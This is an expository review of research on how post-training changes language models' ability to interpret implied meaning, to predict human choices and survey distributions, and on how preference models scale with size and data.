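The high win rates of tuned models depend on the choices of GPT-4.1, which was told to pick the explanation closer to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is a tuned assistant, and tuning makes other models write more like one, so a tuned model could win partly because it describes a joke in the same terms as GPT-4o. This advantage would be greater if the preference data also came from the ratings of similar models, as is common.

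Yu and colleagues asked two trained people to judge 50 pairs for each comparison of stages. They measured agreement between people and GPT-4.1 with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.56 for base against instruction tuning, 0.73 for instruction against preference tuning and 0.67 for preference tuning against base. This agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1's choices were arbitrary, but it does not rule out that people also reward a fluent explanation, or that another good explanation lost because it differed from the reference.

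In one exchange, a boy asks whether alligators will leave you alone if you carry a flashlight, and the reply is that alligators "have their own mind". The base version of the 70B Llama model explained this as uncertainty or scepticism, and the instruction-tuned version as uncertainty and caution. GPT-4.1 chose the instruction-tuned version's explanation because the reference also stresses caution. Both explanations seem reasonable, so losing this comparison is weak evidence of how well the base model understood the reply.

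In another case, the difference was real. A painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and one of the possible replies is "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The OLMo-2 7B base model's explanation was that this does not necessarily offer to move the ladder, which is wrong. The instruction-tuned version's explanation avoided this mistake only because it didn't interpret that reply. The preference-tuned version's explanation was correct: the speaker first acknowledges the oversight and then offers to fix it.

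The direction of the win rates is therefore more reliable than their exact values. The objection applies less to the comparison between the two Llama base models, since neither has had preference tuning. It does not apply to the Cohere results, because no model judges the answers. The two studies have opposite weaknesses, but both find that post-training helps a model of fixed size explain or recognise what a speaker means.

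### Training models on simulated users

In these experiments, the models learned from general-purpose tuning data. A more recent approach is to train a model specifically to take account of what people leave unsaid. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Mind2Dialogue* (September 2026) with three assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Real conversations do not record what people were thinking, so Wang and colleagues simulated the users. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept a hidden description of each user's values, goals, mood and current worries, updated it after every turn, and wrote the user's messages to match. It also played an assistant that could see this description and so respond to needs the user had not expressed. The researchers then trained the three models to give the same answers without seeing the description. The training set had 8,244 examples, of which 3,312 came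 from dialogues and the rest were questions about the simulated users.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same assistants before this training.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following preferences a user gave earlier (PrefEval) | +33.4 | +40.9 | +26.6 |
| Working out beliefs in stories (ToMi) | +1.8 | +7.0 | +2.2 |
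| Working out beliefs from what a character saw (BigToM) | +13.0 | +24.8 | −8.2 |
| Predicting actions from what a character saw (BigToM) | +7.5 | +17.8 | −7.0 |

The first test checks whether a model uses a preference the user stated earlier. For instance, if a user has said she dislikes flying, a later holiday plan should avoid flights. The others test reasoning about what people believe. Each story in BigToM has two versions, and a character's belief is true in one and false in the other, depending on what she has seen. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both versions.

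All three models became much better at following preferences, but OLMo became worse at both BigToM tasks. A model can therefore learn to respond more considerately without getting better at working out what people believe. Wang and colleagues could not determine why OLMo differed. Its pretraining or earlier post-training might be responsible, or the test might be sensitive to the form of OLMo's answers.

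Qwen's score for following preferences rose from 23.4% to 56.8% after training on dialogues written by GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 21.1% on the same test. The models were therefore not simply copying a better one. GPT-4o-mini's answers were more useful as training data because it wrote them with access to the users' hidden thoughts. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, still scored much higher than the trained Qwen model, at 90.8%.

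The type of training example affected what the models learned. Llama's score for following preferences rose from 24.5% to 66.0% when Wang and colleagues trained it only on dialogues, but fell to 22.7% when they used only questions and answers. Questions and answers improved reasoning about beliefs and actions more, raising the average score on the three tests from 40.5% to 52.3%, compared with 46.3% for dialogues. The two training sets also differed in size, so content may not be the only reason for the different results.

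If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a little tuning should give most of the benefit. Llama followed this pattern on another test of preferences, where an eighth of the data raised its score from 33.9% to 44.0% and the rest added less than two points. But on PrefEval, half of the data brought Qwen to 37.9%, and the other half added almost 19 points. More training of this kind can evidently help well after a model has learned the basic format.

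Wang and colleagues did not test real users or vary model size. Their results show that the choice of training data can change a small model a good deal, but they do not show whether a larger model would gain more from the same data or already have the skill.

### How size and post-training interact

The Cohere and Llama models allow a rough comparison of the effects of size and post-training, since in both families the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one. With five examples, this increase in size added about 4 points to the accuracy of Cohere's base models. Tuning added 8 points at 6B and 10 at 52B. On ALTPRAG, the larger Llama base model beat the smaller one 66% of the time, while each fully tuned model beat its own base version 84% to 89% of the time. Post-training therefore improved performance more than an almost ninefold increase in size did on both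 tests, although GPT-4.1's preferences may have inflated the ALTPRAG result.

Tuning can also make up for a much larger difference in size. Cohere's tuned 6B model scored 68.6% with five examples, almost exactly the same as the 175B GPT-3. But size still matters after tuning. Once the prompt made the format clear, the tuned 52B model scored well above the tuned 6B one. That fits the view that tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

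It is less clear whether larger models gain more from tuning overall. Cohere's larger models gained slightly more, but the difference was uncertain. On ALTPRAG, the fully post-trained Llama model beat its base model more often at 70B than at 8B, while for OLMo-2 this happened slightly less often at 32B than at 7B. Size seems to affect which stage of tuning helps most. Instruction tuning was most useful for the smaller models, and preference tuning had its largest effects on the two largest.

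How much size and tuning each matter may also depend on the kind of hint. Ruis and colleagues identified 94 exchanges that people can understand only from the context, such as "Want to stay for a nightcap?" answered with "I've gotta get up early." The table shows the Cohere models' accuracy on these exchanges when the prompt includes five examples.

| | 6B | 52B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.7% | 60.0% |
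| Tuned | 60.2% | 70.1% |

Here the larger size helped about as much as tuning, adding 7 points to the base model and 10 to the tuned one. The result was similar with one example. With only 94 questions, the exact numbers are uncertain, but they are consistent with the prediction that size should matter most where understanding depends on many facts about everyday life.

These were also the exchanges on which GPT-4 remained furthest behind people. With five examples, it got 71% right, while people got 83%. When the examples showed it how to reason before answering, its accuracy rose to 82%. But across all 600 questions, the same method did not change the accuracy of Cohere's tuned 52B model, and it lowered that of text-davinci-001 by 7 points. Writing out the reasoning seems to help only if the model can already reason well about the situation.

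Tuning may also do little for a small model that lacks the necessary knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models with questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. Preference tuning made the larger models more truthful, but the 1.3B InstructGPT, whose answers raters had liked, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

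## Experiments on post-training: predicting what people do

Post-training helps models work out what a speaker means, but it seems to make them slightly worse at predicting what a particular person will do. In the largest test of this, Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments.

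Each entry is a transcript of one person's session. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the string is an English word and another if it isn't. The model receives the instructions and everything in the transcript before a key press. Its score is the negative log-likelihood of the key the person pressed, so predicting a participant's mistake counts as much as predicting a correct answer.

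In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. This held for Qwen, Llama and Olmo models of various sizes, and for post-training that taught models to follow instructions, reason before answering or process images. The prompt format does not explain the difference. Binz and colleagues left out the markers that chat models normally expect around a user's message, but adding them made the post-trained models' predictions worse.

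### Small but consistent losses

The study reports each loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these are very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a random response scored with the post-trained model gets a worse score than one scored with the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

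An effect this small can still appear in nearly every comparison. The standard deviation is large because some responses are much harder to predict than others. If it is 0.6 within an experiment, a d of 0.11 is a rise of 0.066 in negative log-likelihood, which lowers a typical probability of 50% for the actual response to 47%.

The loss appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The psycholinguistics result seems odd, since post-training improves the understanding of hints, but the measure may partly explain it. In the test by Ruis and colleagues, people interpreted about 86% of hints correctly. On such answers, a model that always gives the correct reading a probability of 99% would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.65, while a model that gives it 80% would score 0.42 (lower is better). The surer model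 predicts people worse because they sometimes miss the hint. However, psycholinguistics also includes tasks such as recognising words, so the average does not show what happened on hints.

### Whether overconfidence explains the loss

Binz and colleagues tested whether overconfidence of this kind is the whole explanation. Greater confidence alone would not change which answer a model ranks first, so its accuracy would stay the same. But on experiments with a fixed set of options, the post-trained models were also less accurate, so post-training must have changed which response some of them ranked first. For example, on a reasoning problem that most participants get wrong, a base model may predict the common mistake, while a model trained to give correct answers predicts the correct one.

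Overconfidence may still cause much of the loss. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict another answer. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B was almost as accurate as the base model, at 40.4% against 42.1%. But its negative log-likelihood was 4.10, against 1.50 for the base model, so it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of under 2% instead of 22%. For Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning raised the negative log-likelihood only from 1.57 to 1.76. How overconfident a model becomes evidently depends a good deal on how its developer trains it.

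### Describing the participant

Researchers often try to make a model more human-like by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's real answers. They also included gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results when available.

This made almost no difference. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 and was similar for base and instruction-tuned models. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

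One likely reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. After someone has turned down ten risky gambles, her age adds little to a prediction about the eleventh. Real differences between groups can also help little in predicting what any one member will do. Descriptions may still help a model forecast how a whole group will answer a new question when it has no earlier choices to use.

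### Questions that unite or divide people

SimBench asks for forecasts of that kind, and the effect of post-training on its scores depends on how much people agree. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by normalised entropy, the entropy of people's answers divided by its maximum. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly across the options. They then calculated how much instruction tuning changed the score at each level of disagreement, using 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

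Tuning improved results by up to 40 points where people agreed most, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. With two possible answers, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The train question, at 70 to 30, has an entropy of 0.88, so it falls just inside the range where tuning tends to hurt.

The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94. It is this strong partly because it was calculated from averages over many questions, which vary much less than individual questions. A regression on individual questions explained only 17% of the variation in error, even though it also accounted for the dataset and the model.

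Base models' errors fell as people disagreed more, while tuned models' errors rose. This is also weaker evidence about base models' knowledge than it first appears, because the error of an even guess falls too. On a yes-or-no question, it falls from 0.5 when everyone agrees to zero when people split evenly. A base model that spreads its probability widely because it knows little will therefore do well on divided questions. Some of the base models are close to this, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which scores only 1.2 points more than an even guess overall.

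### A direct gain and an indirect loss

Across all questions, tuning raised the score by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide this into a part that comes from narrower forecasts and a part that comes from everything else. The method needs two regressions:

- One estimates how tuning changes the normalised entropy of a model's forecasts. It lowered the entropy by 0.11.
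- The other estimates how the score depends on tuning and on the entropy of the forecast together. With tuning held constant, a rise of 1 in entropy went with a score 15.60 points higher. With entropy held constant, tuning added 6.46 points.

The indirect effect is the product of −0.11 and 15.60, or −1.74 when calculated from the unrounded values. Adding the direct gain of 6.46 gives the total effect of 4.72. On this account, tuning helps models follow the instruction to imitate a group, and this benefit outweighs the harm from narrower forecasts.

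The exact figures depend on strong assumptions. The analysis uses a single number for the effect of entropy, although spreading out a forecast helps on divided questions and hurts where people agree. More importantly, the direct gain includes every other difference between the two kinds of model. For example, only the tuned models stated percentages in words, so some of the 6.46 points may come from the method of questioning.

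### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

On average, then, instruction tuning improves forecasts in SimBench but worsens predictions in Psych-201. The benchmarks differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Psych-201 | SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | One person's next response | How a group's answers split |
| What it has to go on | That person's session so far | A description of the group |
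| How tuned models give their forecast | Token probabilities | Percentages in words |
| Average effect of instruction tuning | Slightly worse (d = 0.11) | Better by 4.7 points |

The way tuned models give their forecast seems to matter most. Hu and colleagues also tried reading token probabilities from several tuned models. Each scored lower this way than when it stated percentages, and many scored far below zero. If they had used token probabilities throughout, SimBench would probably also have shown tuning making predictions worse.

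Sorensen and colleagues used token probabilities for both base and instruction-tuned models, in three families and on seven datasets. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that is always finite. The instruction-tuned model was further from the target than its base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on a task about drawing balls from an urn. On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions that is also part of SimBench, Gemma's divergence rose from 0.094 for the base model to 0.270 for the instruction-tuned one.

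A model can correctly describe how people's answers split even when its own answers don't follow that split. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

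That is an easy test of knowledge, because the prompt contains the answer. Jang and colleagues also used 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with prompts that did not contain the answer. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people and counted the answers. The resulting split differed from the survey's by a total variation distance of 0.46 on average, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model to estimate the split directly.

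GPT-4o also tended to repeat itself. When it was asked the same question 50 times while simulating the same person, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. This is not necessarily a fault, since a real person might well do the same. But 100 different simulated people should together reproduce the disagreement in the population, and they did not.

Several experiments in the same study link the problem to post-training. The researchers asked models to sample from five simple distributions, such as a fair coin. OLMo 2's average distance from the target rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training does not always increase this distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra pretraining tokens, mostly for programming, had an average distance of 0.17, slightly below the base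 model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.54.

They also added the changes from instruction tuning to the base model's parameters in steps of 25%. The error was larger with the full change than with none of it, and larger still at 125%. However, even the base models of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all did badly on the two targets with an uneven distribution over five options.

Much of the disagreement between SimBench and Psych-201 therefore comes from testing different uses of a model. SimBench measures how well a post-trained model forecasts survey results when asked for percentages. Psych-201 measures token probabilities, which matter when the model is used to simulate one participant at a time.

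### One-off choices and repeated games

Tuning can help or hurt predictions even when researchers read both models in the same way, so the method of questioning does not explain everything. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) took token probabilities from 120 pairs of base and tuned models and measured how well these correlated with people's decisions in several kinds of game.

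Four of the games had many rounds. In one, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other accepts or refuses. In another, a seller who knows whether a product is good recommends it to a buyer, who gradually learns whether to trust the seller. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. The base models' advantage remained when both models received the same prompt format, and it grew with model size.

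Tuned models were better at predicting what people did in games played only once, by about four comparisons to one, and in choices between two lotteries, by about two to one. They also did better in the opening round of the longer games, before the players had any history.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves predictions toward what people ought to do. In a one-off game, people often choose roughly what game theory recommends, and textbooks cover these games at length. After several rounds, people also punish unfair offers, return favours and hold grudges. A model trained to give reasonable and considerate answers may underestimate how often they do so.

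This fits the contrast between SimBench, which has only single questions, and Psych-201, where a transcript can contain a long series of choices. But Binz and colleagues found that tuned models predicted worse in every type of experiment, including risky choices, whereas elsewhere tuned models were better at predicting choices between lotteries. Some of the difference may come from the measures, because overconfidence affects a correlation much less than it affects negative log-likelihood.

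The game study has three limitations. It counts which model wins but does not show by how much, and many of the 120 pairs are closely related to one another. The people also played against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have reacted differently than they would to another person.

### Training a model on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict human behaviour, which ordinary post-training is not designed to do. They used Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded a person's response, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the wording of the instructions.

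The researchers left the original parameters unchanged and trained an added set, called an adapter, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of people's choices under Centaur, the original Llama and models that psychologists had built for each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Psychologists' model |
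|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For new participants, the typical probability that the model assigned to their actual choice rose from 56% to 64%. Binz and colleagues also measured an average improvement of d = 0.28 on the parts of Psych-201 that Centaur had not seen in training. The standard error is 0.10, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even so, the best estimate is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. Post-training can evidently make a model better at predicting people if that is the training objective.

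The results in SimBench are less clear. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur and Minitaur, a version with 8 billion parameters.

| SimBench score | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned on human choices | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | −0.2 | 16.6 |

At 70B, ordinary instruction tuning helped about twice as much as training on human choices. Hu and colleagues explain that the instruction-tuned model did best where people agree, while Centaur, the model trained on human choices, kept more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement. At 8B, though, Minitaur, which was also trained on human choices, is almost 15 points ahead of the instruction-tuned model.

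The two models also differed in how they were questioned, as well as in how they were trained. The researchers classed Centaur as a base model, so they used its token probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model stated percentages. SimBench consists largely of survey questions, but most of Centaur's training data came from laboratory tasks. A score of 8.5 against 16.6 therefore does not establish that general instruction tuning is the better way to train a forecaster.

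### Size after training on human choices

If a small adapter has this much effect, the 70 billion parameters underneath may not be necessary. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters in the same way as Centaur. They focused on eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, because the others also differ in how much of a transcript they can read.

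Model size made little difference to predictions for new participants in familiar experiments. Fine-tuning lowered the negative log-likelihood by 0.19 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters lowered it by 0.02. With a large enough adapter, the 0.6B model matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which is over a hundred times as large.

Size mattered much more on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that the models had not trained on. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the score of fine-tuned Qwen models by 0.10 and that of fine-tuned Llama models by 0.17, nearly as much as before fine-tuning. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models scored higher on these experiments than the 14B Qwen base model did without fine-tuning.

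Training on human choices can thus make up for a model's smaller size when the task is familiar, but not when it is new. Ziems and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models on a much smaller part of Psych-101, where size helped on some experiments but not others. The weakness on new tasks matters in practice because researchers would most like a simulator for experiments that nobody has run yet.

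### Criticism of Centaur

Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without using the task. People often repeat themselves, so a model could do well by continuing the pattern of earlier key presses. Oh and Gobet describe two earlier studies, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, each covering four experiments. In these studies, Centaur kept much of its accuracy after the researchers removed the instructions or left only the history of choices.

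Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments with their own models. They measured how much of the models' advantage over random guessing remained:

- Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of it.
- When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did slightly worse than random guessing.
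- With only the history of choices, they did worse still.

The models therefore depend heavily on what participants saw, though the test probably exaggerates how heavily. A well-calibrated model that lacks information should do no worse than guessing. These models did worse, which suggests that their predictions also suffered because they had never trained on text like the altered prompts.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, raise a more serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate participants. Predicting a person's next choice from her real history is easier than generating a whole session of choices. They had models choose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds switched. A rule that repeats the previous choice predicts most of a person's choices correctly, because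 people seldom switch. But when the rule plays by itself, it keeps repeating its first choice, even after the odds switch.

Centaur had some of the same weakness. It predicted choices better than an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, but when it played alone, it adapted less to the switch, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. The choices in this test came from a standard mathematical model of learning instead of real people. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with people on a card-sorting task it had not trained on. Centaur made far more errors than people did, and a model designed for the task predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

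In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, and the evidence conflicts on whether Centaur does the same. Binz and colleagues reported that it explored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found no sign that it explored more when more choices remained. The original test compared statistics that summarise a whole run, while the later one tracked how often the models chose the better option from round to round, so Centaur may match people's summary statistics but not their round-by-round behaviour.

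Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. The paper *Centaur* presents the model as a step toward a unified theory of the mind, but *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), similar behaviour alone cannot show that a system thinks like a person. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur has only one task, completing stories about participants, however many experiments those stories describe. These objections challenge Centaur as an explanation of cognition but do not undermine its predictions, and *Zenon's Demon* explicitly accepts that it predicts well.

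### Training methods that preserve the spread of answers

Newer methods try to keep post-training from narrowing the range of a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues collected tasks in which many answers are possible, including opinion surveys, individual people's preferences and random draws. They fine-tuned base models on some of these tasks and tested them on others from separate sources. Each example describes a task and lists several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. To predict well, it has to spread its probability over all the answers that could come next.

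On the seven datasets held out from training, these models were closer to the target distribution than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equal in 10 and worse in one. Their average divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones. The method worked just as well on this measure when training started from instruction-tuned models. The narrowing of answers can therefore be reversed, which is further evidence that ordinary post-training preserves much of a model's knowledge about people. However, the new models do worse than ordinary assistants on general tests, scoring about the same as base models.

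Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use reinforcement learning instead. Ordinary rewards are a poor fit because they score one answer at a time, and no single answer can show whether a model gets the proportions right. Giving a whole group of answers the same score fails too, because the algorithm learns from differences within the group. Their method has the model answer the same prompt 64 times and gives each answer its own reward:

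reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other 63)

Suppose the target for the train question is 70/30, but the model outputs "flip" 60 times and "do nothing" four times. Each "flip" then gets a reward of 2 × (0.70 − 59/63), or −0.47, and each "do nothing" gets 2 × (0.30 − 3/63), or 0.50. Training makes the underrepresented answer more common until the shares match the target.

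The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on urn problems and international survey questions whose prompts gave the target percentages. On new prompts of both kinds, the training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what random sampling would cause. The trained model also followed the stated percentages more closely than an ordinary Llama assistant with 8 billion parameters. The Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 percentage points.

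Most of these results show that a model can learn to follow percentages it is given, which is different from knowing what people think. When the prompts left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, for instance from a respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69% of the excess error. This task is closer to real forecasting, and the result suggests that the small model already had some of the relevant knowledge.

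It is less certain how far such training carries over to other subjects. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that models trained to match people's answers also matched them on new questions in the same domain. How well the models did on other topics depended on how closely those topics were related to the training topic, as politics is to trust in institutions. Some of the models also became less creative and worse at unrelated tasks, so a model trained to predict people may need to be separate from the assistant that advises them.

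## Experiments with models trained to predict human preferences

Developers already train preference models to predict which of two answers a person will choose. Training an assistant with such a model tends to make the assistant worse at predicting behaviour, but the preference model itself learns only to predict choices. Researchers can study size and data separately by training preference models of several sizes on the same comparisons, or the same model on different comparisons.

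### Turning choices into scores

A preference model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number, the score r. The model scores each answer to a request, and the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

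P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will choose A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training then moves the two scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second. The adjustment is about twice as large in the second case because the prediction was further off.

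The scores can represent disagreement between people. If many people compare the same two answers and 69% choose A, the loss is lowest when the model scores A 0.8 higher than the other answer. But these models are usually measured by accuracy, which is how often the answer a person chose has the higher score. Disagreement limits accuracy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, so even a perfect model would match a rater's choices only 72% to 83% of the time. The limit is 72% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

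### An early estimate of what size and data add

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with an assistant and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. Each model saw every comparison only once, so its accuracy during training also shows how much more data helps. The researchers fitted one formula to the results:

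accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D/80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the comparisons by any factor adds about twice as much accuracy as multiplying the parameters by the same factor, so tripling the comparisons adds about as much as using ten times the parameters. Both effects are small. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, but if it is the natural logarithm, ten times the comparisons adds 3.5 percentage points and ten times the parameters adds 1.6.

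These models are now old, and the formula describes only one set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues warn that results on other data "look quite different". When they used people's choices between summaries, the results changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries.

Larger models also seem better able to learn two conflicting standards at once, a benefit the formula leaves out. For a second dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and what makes an answer harmless can conflict with what makes it helpful. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

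In the formula, every doubling of the data adds the same amount of accuracy. A more recent experiment, using a different measure, found that each doubling helps slightly less than the one before. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. At all three sizes, the quality of the chosen answers grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though an ordinary logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest model. The trend also held when random noise changed a third of the training labels. A 70B preference model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment measures how fast small models learn a large model's preferences, which may be more consistent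 than people's.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They formed 15 million pairs, each with two answers to the same question, and counted the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other data. The table shows how the loss on each kind of test changed during training.

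| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting flawed answers | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Questions with right answers | No improvement | Mixed | Improved on all six tests |
| Subjective preferences | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

The flawed answers look good but contain planted errors or miss the point of the question. Bai and colleagues had found that their preference models could score such answers far too highly. In one example, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other confidently explains that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes (the real number is 270). The models scored the second much higher. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that more data makes such mistakes less common, even in small models.

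On tests with right answers, which cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, the effects of data quantity and model size depend on each other. The 7B model improved slightly on two of these tests but got worse on others, such as very hard science questions. A preference model probably has to be able to identify the correct answer before it can learn to prefer it.

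The subjective tests used choices made by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. More data soon stopped helping and sometimes made the loss worse. The 1.5B model did clearly worse than the 7B and 72B models, which were about equally good.

### Style or disagreement

Wang and colleagues think that style explains much of the missing trend. StackExchange users tend to vote for longer answers, and the models at first relied on length even more than the voters did. Early in training, they were right on 82% of pairs that the longer answer had won but only 57% of those that the shorter one had won. Accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs won by the shorter answer and hardly changed on the others. Larger models and longer training both reduced the influence of length. If Chatbot Arena users often choose an answer because it is longer, a model that gives length less weight will predict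 their choices less accurately, even if it has become better at judging content.

To test this, the researchers corrected each model's scores for length, lists, headings and bold text, choosing the weights that best fitted the test data. The 72B model then did better than the 7B one, except at predicting GPT-4's choices, so style had apparently hidden an advantage of size. More training data still did not help after the correction. Style also doesn't explain the results for trained annotators well, because the correction hardly changed them. Wang and colleagues leave this question open and suspect that voters and annotators differ in other ways too.

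Another possible explanation is that raters disagree so much that their judgements contain little a model could predict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices between answers reflect no underlying preference, and no amount of data would help a model predict those choices.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues provides evidence that this isn't the main explanation. They fine-tuned models on three other sets of comparisons, with and without first training them on the forum data. The table gives the models' style-corrected accuracy at predicting Chatbot Arena users' choices.

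| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B after forum training | 72B | 72B after forum training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs, trained annotators) | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs, labelled by AI) | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs, mixed sources) | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Forum training helped in all six cases, and helped the larger model more each time. The models had therefore learned something from the votes about what people like, which showed once fine-tuning had adapted them to a different kind of rater. This suggests that the main problem was a mismatch between the voters and the raters.

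People's ratings are still harder to predict when people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' ratings of pairs of answers with people's. The correlation was 0.42 for a Llama assistant with 1 billion parameters and 0.43 for one with 70 billion. On the 60% of pairs that divided people most, it fell to 0.23 and 0.26. The larger model did only slightly better in both cases. Some of this fall is expected, because people's average ratings vary less when every pair is contested.

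Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of raters would choose each label. The tasks included hate speech, emotions and the HelpSteer2 comparisons of chatbot answers. Larger models were generally better at predicting the majority label, but size helped less with predicting how raters split, especially where they disagreed most. On HelpSteer2, larger models were better at identifying which pairs would divide raters, but the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only 0.23.

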